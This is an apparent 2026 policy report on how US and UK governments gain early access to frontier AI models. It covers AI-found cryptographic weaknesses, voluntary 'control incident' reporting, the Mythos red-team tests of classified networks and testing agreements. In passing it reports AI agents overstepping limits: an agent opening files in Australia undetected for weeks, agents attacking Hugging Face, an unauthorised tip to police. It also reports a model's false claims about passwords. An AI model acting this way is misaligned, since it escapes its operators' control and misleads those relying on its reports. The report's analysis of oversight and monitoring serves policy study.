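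Anthropic had published that one on 30 November, in four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Even quantum computers are supposed to be unable to solve these problems, so two of the standards meant to replace today's encryption depend on them: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. According to the company's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), unreleased Claude models had found an algorithm for quantum computers that solves some of the problems behind both standards "asymptotically faster" than earlier methods, meaning that its advantage appears only as the keys become very large. For the key sizes people use, it is far slower than existing methods.

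The attack is no use to a spy. Three independent researchers told NPR, in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that it would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 qubits, the basic units of such a machine. That computer would need many more atoms than the observable universe contains. But Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind both standards use. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

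Anthropic shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the United States government before publishing, but did not say when. According to NPR, researchers in the field learned of the finding after a workshop at MIT in mid-November, and over the weekend before publication many who had attended appeared online as members of a "Cryptographic Incident Review Group". It is unclear whether the government heard before these academics did.

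The second discovery became public on 2 December, when the NSA warned that leading AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. It called the threat significant. A United States official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had just published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The companies had told the government privately, but the official would not name them. No public source shows how long before the warning they did so.

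The NSA did not name the affected system. But it and the companies urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, which includes the lattice standards, so the new weakness is probably in the older systems that these standards replace. The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said people should assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most common older types, could be vulnerable. He also wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give the details.

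On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, issued a joint statement that the advances did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. The two statements can both be true, although the press treated them as conflicting. A weakness can be significant without being immediate if nobody can exploit it yet, and without being widespread if it affects only certain systems. The NSA also said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. A weakness that becomes usable in five years is therefore already a serious problem for a diplomatic cable that must stay secret for twenty, though it hardly matters for a card payment.

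People who had not been briefed could not tell which of these applied to them. Bitcoin fell to a two-year low, while shares in two large security companies rose more than 13%. The advice contained little new information, because the agency had been urging the same change for years. As recently as 1 October, NSA (2026) had announced measures to move national security systems to post-quantum algorithms. The advice became more urgent in December, and only those who had seen the discovery could judge whether the urgency was justified.

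The government heard about these discoveries before the public did, but it heard about the Medicare breach months late. One reason may be that Anthropic knew about its models' results sooner than OpenAI knew about the breach. Anthropic's researchers were evaluating what its models could do in cryptography, so they were already looking for results. No one at OpenAI had asked an agent to open files in Australia, and the company found out only afterwards that one had.

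Even so, there was no settled procedure to follow. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said when it published earlier cryptographic results that it had not resolved how researchers, companies and governments should respond if a model found a flaw in a system protecting critical infrastructure. In December the companies told the government and at least one other firm, then supported a public warning without details. This gave defenders time to act without showing attackers where to look. It also left the NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, knowing something most of the world's network owners did not.

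### What the October practices ask developers to report

On 16 October CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while a company trains or tests AI agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls them the most detailed federal guidance yet on securing test environments. The agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order requires the term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov.

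The central term in NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is "control incident", meaning an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and so breaks the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep people in charge. It need not affect anyone outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Including near-misses matters for agencies that want to know what models can do, because an agent that almost leaves a test environment may reveal as much about its ability as one that succeeds.

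According to The Vanguard USA, developers should first meet their existing legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They should then voluntarily share information about control incidents and near-misses with CAISI and the NSA's security centre for AI. They should also coordinate with the parties affected and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible. A separate Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

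Some of the 2026 cases fit the definition easily. The guidance gives unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example, which describes the tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's misconfigured tests are less clear. If a company tells a model to attack a target in a simulation and the target turns out to be real, a lawyer could argue that the model was following instructions. But the guidance also mentions agents that exploit a misconfiguration caused by human error, which seems to cover such cases.

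The definition excludes attacks that people direct, such as the GTG-1002 hacking campaign of 2025. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so an agent hijacked by malicious text planted in its input is treated as instructed. Directed attacks may be the most valuable kind of incident for an intelligence agency to hear about. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, while in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. A victim of state hackers may therefore have a legal duty to report the intrusion, but the new practices do not call for the developer to report what it knows about the attack.

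The earlier practices deal with OpenAI's problem in Australia, which was finding the incident at all. Developers should watch for unexpected activity and test whether their monitoring works. One suggested method is to place canaries, which are markers that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not. Developers should also set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel could have helped in July, when Hugging Face knew of the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

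When something goes wrong, a developer should preserve the model's parameters and the test environment as far as an investigation requires. Participants at a NIST workshop in May said that AI systems may respond differently to similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident afterwards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Ordinary network monitoring may also miss a change in a model's behaviour or an action the agent had no permission to take.

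The TechRadar article criticises the guidance for being written for the laboratories, although none of the organisations harmed in the incidents it lists was training or testing an agent at the time. It recommends instead that victims keep their own logs for longer and check an agent's account of its actions. Its writer has a commercial interest in such advice, but the 84 days in the Australian case support it. CAISI, the NSA and CISA are all American, so under these practices an agency in Canberra or London would hear directly from a developer only if the incident had affected it. Otherwise it would have to wait for Washington to pass the information on or for the developer to tell the public.

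At the meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. By then they are also to announce a process for controls to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Better monitoring could shorten the weeks that pass before a developer learns what its agent has done. The reported milestones set no deadline for the developer to then tell a government.

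## What do intelligence and military agencies know that developers do not?

When the NSA or Cyber Command plans to break into a foreign network, its staff know the target, what they want from it and what would give them away, while the company whose model they use normally knows none of this.

Some of the agencies' knowledge comes from intelligence that no AI company collects. The NSA takes in intercepted foreign communications and signals from radars and weapons systems, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, told senators in April that Cyber Command is in daily contact with malicious hackers, including some who work for hostile states (*Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, 2026). He named Section 702, a law that permits surveillance of foreigners abroad, as one of the command's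 main sources on cyber threats. The command also sends teams to hunt for intruders on partner countries' networks, and ran more than two dozen of these "hunt forward" missions in 2025.

A developer can see what hackers ask its own model to do, but Cyber Command's teams can see what hackers do inside a network, whether they use that model, another company's or none. The command passes some of this on. It frequently publishes samples of the malicious software its teams find, and it exchanges information with more than a hundred companies through a voluntary programme called UNDERADVISEMENT. Rudd, who was seeking the Senate's support at the time, credited the programme with significant operational successes but gave no figures.

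Agencies also hold a secret number of exploits for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers do not know about. Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, said that zero-days were once mainly a tool of states but that ransomware groups may now get more of them, according to Jamison (2026) in *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations*. Models can also make an agency's exploits useless. If Mythos finds a flaw that the NSA has been using and the software's maker patches it, the NSA loses a way into its target and Anthropic never learns of the loss. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 serious flaws found between April and late May, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Nobody outside the agencies can say how many of those flaws, if any, the agencies were already using.

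AI companies disclosed a cryptographic weakness to the government before December. The NSA told operators of national security systems to isolate and monitor whatever they could not fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. It is also not publicly known whether the agency learned of the weakness from the companies or had found it earlier.

### Why a test score does not answer an operator's question

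A cyber test usually records whether a model completed a task, but an operator wants to know whether the model can enter a particular network by a certain date, get what the operation needs and leave unnoticed.

Suppose that a model's exploit works on one attempt in five. In a test that allows 20 attempts, the model will succeed at least once almost 99% of the time. On a live network, a failed attempt may crash a program or set off an alarm. If the defenders notice one failure in ten and then shut the attacker out, the chance of getting in falls to about 71%, even with unlimited attempts. If they notice half of the failures, it falls to 33%. The same model therefore gets different results depending on the defenders. An agency may have studied them for years, while a developer would have to guess how often they notice a failure.

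Military agencies also consider damage to systems other than the target. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, said that if his staff trained a model to hack an entire country, they would know beforehand about its hospitals and schools, and would then "prove it out, making sure the model is doing what we say". Typical capture-the-flag exercises don't include such sites, so a model may lose no points for disabling a neighbouring machine on its way to the flag. Novotny also ruled out using a tool with no human oversight. Scoring a model working alone therefore tests a use that Cyber Command says it would avoid, and doesn't show how well the model works with a person approving its steps.

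A test can also understate how useful a model would be to an agency. Mythos Preview failed on a simulated industrial control network when it had to find a way through by itself. An agency might already have a stolen password, a map of the real network and an exploit for the hardest step, and need the model only for the rest.

Agencies could ask developers to design better tests, but the request itself may be secret. A company asked to measure how quietly its model can get past one brand of security software could probably guess that the agency's next target uses that software. An agency can avoid this by running the tests itself, and if it has several companies' models, it can run them all against the same target. The NSA's deputy director has said that the agency wants access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Cyber Command is building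 systems that let its operators switch between models, including Chinese ones.

### Mythos on classified American systems

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made one such test public on 11 June. Citing Rudd, he told a Senate banking committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. The Economist quoted the remark, and it spread widely online.

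Ten days later Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, posted a correction from an unnamed American official. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), the official said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack a network to find its weaknesses. On 23 June an unnamed official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing, and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. That did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Joshi and the Associated Press may have spoken to the same person, so the two accounts may not be independent.

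A vulnerability is a flaw in a system, such as a programming mistake that lets a program accept more data than it has room for. To break in, an attacker must reach the flawed program, write an exploit that works despite the system's protections, and gain control of something that matters. Many flaws are useless to an attacker because one of these steps is impossible. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Claude Opus 4.6 started with real flaws and hardly ever produced a working exploit. Mythos could therefore have found flaws in every system it examined without breaking into any of them.

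But the official's correction covers only what Mythos did within hours. It does not rule out that the model, or the people running it, exploited the flaws later, so Warner may have been right about the break-ins even if he was wrong about their speed. The official also spoke of "certain" vulnerabilities, which neither confirms nor contradicts "almost all". The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

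The most important missing fact is where the model started. Classified networks are generally cut off from the internet, so an outside attacker would first need a corrupt insider, an infected device or some other way in. If the testers placed Mythos inside the network, they learned what an intruder could do once inside. If they also gave the model a login or the programs' source code, its task was easier still. Nobody has said publicly how many systems they tested, whether defenders were watching, how much computing power the model could use, or how long a team of human experts would have needed to find the same flaws.

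The intelligence agencies know at least some of these answers. Anthropic took part, but how much of the results it saw is unknown. Officials may have told the company that its model found flaws without giving details, since a list of weaknesses in classified systems would be highly classified. In that case Anthropic would know that Mythos had done well on the most realistic targets it had yet faced, but not which specific things it did well.

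### Anthropic's engineers inside the NSA

In June the Financial Times, citing "people familiar with the arrangement", reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA (Tom's Hardware, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). The engineers reportedly show officials how to use Mythos and build custom applications for them. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) adds that the agency first ran the model on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and had begun to explore offensive uses.

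Some coverage overstated the evidence. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* names China and Iran as targets, but the article says it is unclear whether the engineers are involved in active operations. In August, current and former officials told the New York Times that the NSA's use of Mythos was "experimental" and that tests were under way to see whether the model could hack into highly protected foreign networks (*U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, 2026, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer). Both reports say the NSA was exploring Mythos as an offensive tool, but neither describes an actual intrusion.

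If the arrangement is as reported, the NSA gains people who know how to get the most out of the model. They can tell an analyst whether a failure comes from the model, the harness or a small token budget. They also know the model's recurring errors, such as the false claims about passwords in the GTG-1002 campaign. An operator who relied on such a claim could waste an opportunity or alert the target.

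Anthropic's engineers would see the model do work that Anthropic's own tests do not cover. They could learn which tasks analysts give it, where it loses track during a long operation, and which refusals hinder authorised work. This could help the company build a better model or a more realistic test, even if the engineers were not told the name of a target.

How much the engineers learn depends on what the agency lets them see. A security clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets up to a certain level, but does not entitle them to see all of them. Agencies divide their most sensitive programmes into compartments, each open only to people who need its contents for their work. An engineer might build a tool that searches code for flaws without learning whose code it is, how the NSA obtained it or whether an operation later succeeded. The engineers' clearances are not public.

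Most of the people who train Anthropic's next model work outside the NSA, and the engineers could tell them only what the agency had approved for release. The NSA might let the engineers report that the model gives up too early on long tasks, but not share the example that proves it. Anthropic also has secrets that its staff may not share with the NSA, such as its training methods and other customers' records. Because there are only about six of these engineers, what Anthropic and the NSA learn from each other also depends a good deal on what each engineer happens to work on.

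### Commercial models on top-secret networks

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Rudd set up a task force across the NSA and Cyber Command to get commercial models onto the most highly classified networks, known as "high-side" systems, faster. He announced it in an internal email that leaked to Politico, whose report The Decoder summarises in *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. The task force is to assess how the agencies can run the models safely on these networks. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and most of the technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center.

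The task force's purpose appears to include attack as well as defence. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Plans to Adopt and Weaponize Latest Cyber-Capable AI Models* quotes Politico's description of its remit as covering "all aspects" of the Pentagon's missions. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, told Politico that AI tools were becoming essential for both defensive and offensive operations. He no longer works there, so his remark is weaker evidence of the task force's plans. Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026) reports that by early May the Pentagon had also signed new agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as part of a wider effort to put AI on its classified and unclassified networks.

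An ordinary customer sends requests over the internet to computers that the developer runs or rents. An isolated network has no connection to those computers, so someone must install the model's parameters, a harness and tools on approved computers inside the network. Every request then stays there, which keeps the agency's plans secret. Otherwise, the developer, or a spy working there, could infer from a series of questions about one type of router whose network the agency was about to enter.

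The developer can no longer see how the agency uses its model, so it cannot count failures, notice misuse or search the records for actions nobody requested. OpenAI took weeks to discover the Medicare breach, even though it controlled the model. If the same thing happened on a top-secret network, only the agency could find it.

The developer also cannot check whether the agency respects its conditions. In February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its products for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons outside human control. Hegseth refused, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and banned its products from military use, though the NSA kept using Mythos. Even if Hegseth had agreed, Anthropic would have had to take his word that the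 military was keeping to the conditions on an isolated network.

An isolated agency can also fall behind, because its installed model stays the same until someone brings in a new one. Anthropic has followed April's Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, so an agency still running Mythos Preview could have excellent test results for a model its developer has already replaced three times. An old model may still be valuable to an agency that has built a good harness around it and learned where it fails, but it is a poor guide to what a foreign service could do with a newer one.

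Agencies do not always wait long for new models. An anonymous Pentagon official told the New York Times that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. It is unclear whether this was on a classified network. Google's own staff had probably been using the model for weeks before the release.

### What National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 orders

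President Trump addressed several of these problems on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. The stated aim is to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. An agency that fully met this aim would still be behind the developers, whose newest models are not yet public.

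Another provision may slow updates. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Operators can then trust that the model will behave as it did when the agency tested it. But each significant update needs approval, and the agency keeps using the older version while officials consider it.

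A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Anthropic cut off Mythos 5 to comply with the Commerce Department's export controls, and some NSA analysts lost access, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to Defense One. One of them said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. The memorandum guards against a company withdrawing a system on its own, but in this case a government order caused the withdrawal. A copy on the NSA's computers would have kept running, though the agency would still have needed permission to use it. The official who spoke to Joshi said the red teams' permission came through Project Glasswing and had ended. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI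 model* (2026). It is unclear whether the NSA was one of them.

Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes including testing and sharing threat intelligence, and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers. An agency could therefore keep learning about a company's models after the government stops buying them for general use. It is not publicly known whether the NSA's work with Anthropic depends on such an exception.

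Other orders would help agencies build their own knowledge and share it with one another. By 3 September officials were to produce a plan for secure computing facilities and a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress provides the money. By 3 October they were to submit standard testing methods, classified where necessary, and begin exchanging models and data across separately secured networks. Without such exchanges, two agencies on different networks could test the same model and never compare results. The Director of National Intelligence must also prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, including how other countries use it. American developers can study a Chinese company's published model but have no comparable way to learn how a Chinese intelligence service uses it.

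Less of this knowledge is likely to reach the developers. The memorandum directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect American AI technology from theft and sabotage. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff and running joint red-team exercises. Nothing in the published text requires an agency to tell a developer how its model performed in an operation, though the classified annex, due by 3 September, might require this.

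## What early access did governments obtain between 2023 and May 2026?

Between 2023 and May 2026, the United States government ordered companies to send it reports on new AI models and asked them to let its own staff test the models. Britain asked to test models but did not order companies to report.

| Date | Arrangement | What the government would get | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Three companies' promise to Britain | "Early or priority access" to models | Voluntary |
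| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (United States) | Reports on training, security and the companies' own tests | Compulsory until January 2025 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit plan | Testing before and after release | Voluntary |
| August 2024 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the US AI Safety Institute | Major new models, before and after release | Voluntary |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind's, Microsoft's and xAI's agreements with CAISI, and new terms for the older two | Models before and after release, with classified testing possible | Voluntary |

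### The duty to report under Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing powerful general models or planned to (Federal Register, 2023). The companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the models' parameters, how those parameters were protected, and the results of their own red-team tests. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, they had to include the results of any tests of a model's ability to find software flaws and write exploits.

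The duty applied at first to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The same order also required companies to report computing clusters above a certain size, the smallest of which could perform that many operations in about twelve days at full speed. Biden could compel the reports under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

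The department sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline for doing so. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports after the survey. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) would also require companies to declare any model they planned to develop within the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's detailed questions, and the bureau would keep the answers confidential.

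An agency would have gained most from the six-month outlook, which would have required a company to reveal that it was training a large model even if it never planned to release it. Test results would have arrived more slowly. If the rule had been in force in 2026 and Mythos Preview had passed the computing threshold, Anthropic would have declared the training in advance. But its report on the quarter in which staff began using the model could not have been complete before 31 March, a week before the public announcement, and the bureau's questions could have added another month.

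Under the order, officials would in effect receive a written briefing on a company's own tests. Companies did not have to hand over a model, and a company that had never tested exploit writing had no results on it to report.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to CIO Dive, he called the requirement to submit safety tests too burdensome and bad for innovation.

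### What companies promised Britain

Britain had obtained its first promise of access four months before Biden signed the order. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Prime Minister Sunak (2023) announced on 12 June that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to models for research and safety. Early access suggests a model that the public cannot yet use, but priority access could mean only better service on one already on sale. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

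The promise became more definite in November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten participating companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and xAI. A UK government press release described a plan to test models before and after release, with governments taking part especially where national security was at stake. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament said the companies would support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next version of their models and work with Britain's new AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, to allow testing before release. The word "appropriate" left each company room to decide how much testing to support.

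Less than seven months later, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned whether the companies were keeping their word. Its report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), raised concern at suggestions that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to Wired-Gov. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, adds that the committee asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused, because a refusal would break the Bletchley agreement. Suggestions are weaker evidence than documented refusals, and the request implies that the committee could not name the developers itself. Some models may also have gone untested because a company offered access too late, or on terms the institute could not use.

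In the spring of 2024, UK AISI described the Bletchley commitment more loosely, as an agreement to "collaborate on safety evaluations". A company could do that by discussing methods without handing over a model.

In January 2025 the UK government agreed with a parliamentary committee that AI needed its own legislation and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Access nevertheless remained voluntary. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had cooperated with earlier testing by choice and was legally free to stop.

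### The agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" from each company before and after release. American officials could now run the models themselves. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

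*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the companies' memoranda with the institute were not legally binding. NIST's announcement does not define a "major" model or set a minimum time for testing, so the institute could receive a model only days before its release.

For 144 days, until Trump rescinded Biden's order, the United States had both a reporting requirement for companies and an agreement to test models. The institute could have used the reports to decide which models to ask for, and the tests to check whether the reports were accurate. The institute and the office that surveyed the companies both belonged to the Commerce Department, but it is not publicly known whether the institute saw the survey answers. The quarterly reports were still a proposal when the public comment period closed in October.

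### Bringing in the intelligence agencies

The reports and the models both went to the Commerce Department, which conducts no intelligence operations. In October 2024, Biden issued a national security memorandum that gave the NSA's AI Security Center 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of whether models could detect, generate or worsen cyber threats (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2024). The tests were to assess how far a misused model could speed up offensive operations. The deadline fell in February 2025, a month after Biden left office. It is not publicly known whether the NSA met it.

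The memorandum was vaguer about where the NSA would get the models. To test for nuclear risks, the Energy Department had to set up the technical and legal means of moving companies' private models into secure facilities, and finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. The paragraph on the NSA contains no such instructions. The AI Safety Institute had to seek voluntary tests of at least two unreleased models within 180 days, covering hacking among other dangers, but only "subject to private sector cooperation". Without that cooperation, the NSA could have been left with only public models to test.

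The institute was to assess the dangers of commercial models, while any agency that wanted to use a model for national security had to decide for itself whether the model was suitable. Agencies that tested models were to send the institute their results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was to tell the developer, though secrecy might prevent it from sharing the evidence.

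In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members, including the NSA, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. The members were to jointly develop new tests and carry out risk assessments and red-team exercises. This meant NSA specialists could help test a model that its developer had agreed to give only to the institute.

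TRAINS continued after the change of government, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. NIST does not say how many of them can run a model themselves and how many see only the results.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements provide for evaluations before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but NIST's announcement does not say which terms changed. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier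 AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. "Frequently" implies that some models arrive with their safeguards in place, and reduced safeguards may still block the requests that cyber testers most want to try.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where agencies can keep their targets secret from the developer. NIST's statement that the agreements allow such tests does not show that any had taken place by May. NIST also says that evaluators from across the government may take part, so the NSA could gain access to a company's unreleased model through CAISI.

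By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month if all of them came after the August 2024 agreements. NIST does not say how many different models they covered, how many included hacking or how long each took, and the total may include tests of models already on sale. Officials might learn less from ten brief tests of one model than from one long test, even though the ten would add more to the total.

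NIST's statement that some of the tested models "remain unreleased" is more informative, because it means that some officials had first-hand knowledge of models the public could not use by the time of the announcement. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that CAISI had been evaluating OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release since 2024, so Mythos was not the reason it started testing early.

### Seeing only what a company submits

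Under a voluntary agreement, a company chooses which model and version to submit, and when. CAISI can test that model thoroughly and still not know whether the company has a stronger one. If the America First Policy Institute is right that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, this is a serious gap. A company may also submit an early version and continue training it, so that the government tests a weaker model than the one customers eventually receive.

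Critics made a similar objection in Britain after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from pre-release testing there. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, who wrote that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent".

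Defenders of voluntary access can reply that it brought in five leading American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their agreements after Biden's reporting duty ended in January 2025. Developers have also supplied unreleased models and versions without safeguards, whereas Biden's order required only information. They benefit from cooperating because CAISI can draw on national security expertise that few companies have, and because they can tell customers that the government has tested their models.

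But the companies may have cooperated partly to avoid a law. Axios reports that CAISI announced the May agreements a day after news that the administration was considering more oversight, possibly including government clearance of new models before release. This timing is weak evidence, because officials are unlikely to have negotiated three agreements in a day. But MLex also describes the wider sharing of models with American and British testers as part of attempts "to keep strict US and UK rules at bay". If so, companies may give testers less access once they no longer expect strict rules.

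The five developers do not include Meta or Amazon Web Services, although both took part in the Bletchley agreement. They also do not include Safe Superintelligence, which may never release a model and so may never be due for a pre-release test.

On this evidence, officials learned more from voluntary access to models than they could have from written reports about them. But the reporting duty could have revealed models they had not been given, which voluntary access could not. If Biden's order had still been in force in 2026, OpenAI would have had to report training the unnamed model that helped to attack Hugging Face, provided it passed the computing threshold, even if the company did not plan to release it.

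A month after the May agreements, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a fuller process for early access but kept it voluntary. The Record reported that Senator Warner welcomed the order but criticised the administration for revoking an earlier one that did some of the same things.

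## How does the classified United States testing process work?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary procedure for developers to submit models before release. The agencies had to consult the White House and the Commerce Department on both.

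### The clauses of section 3

Clause (a), as printed in the Federal Register, requires the agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. This benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model that is poor at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

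NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the head of CISA, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy in the White House. The wording is not entirely clear about whether he only sets the threshold or also decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it to mean that he does both.

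Under clause (b), a developer may ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer may also help choose those partners, who receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the period back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come weeks before public release, although press reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order refers to "other" trusted partners, which implies that the government is itself one. The wording "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that hands over its model one day ahead would still comply.

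Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. A developer may therefore release a model without asking NSA's director, even if he considers it dangerous. But the government has other powers, such as the export controls it placed on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order.

### One model, day by day

The table shows a hypothetical case in which a developer cooperates fully and gives officials the whole 30 days. It starts on the day staff begin to use the model. The dates are invented, apart from the 30-day period.

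| Day | What happens | The government's position |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | The developer trains the model | Knows nothing |
| 0 | Staff begin to use the model | Knows nothing |
| 15 | The developer asks whether the model is covered | Knows of the model, and whatever the developer tells it |
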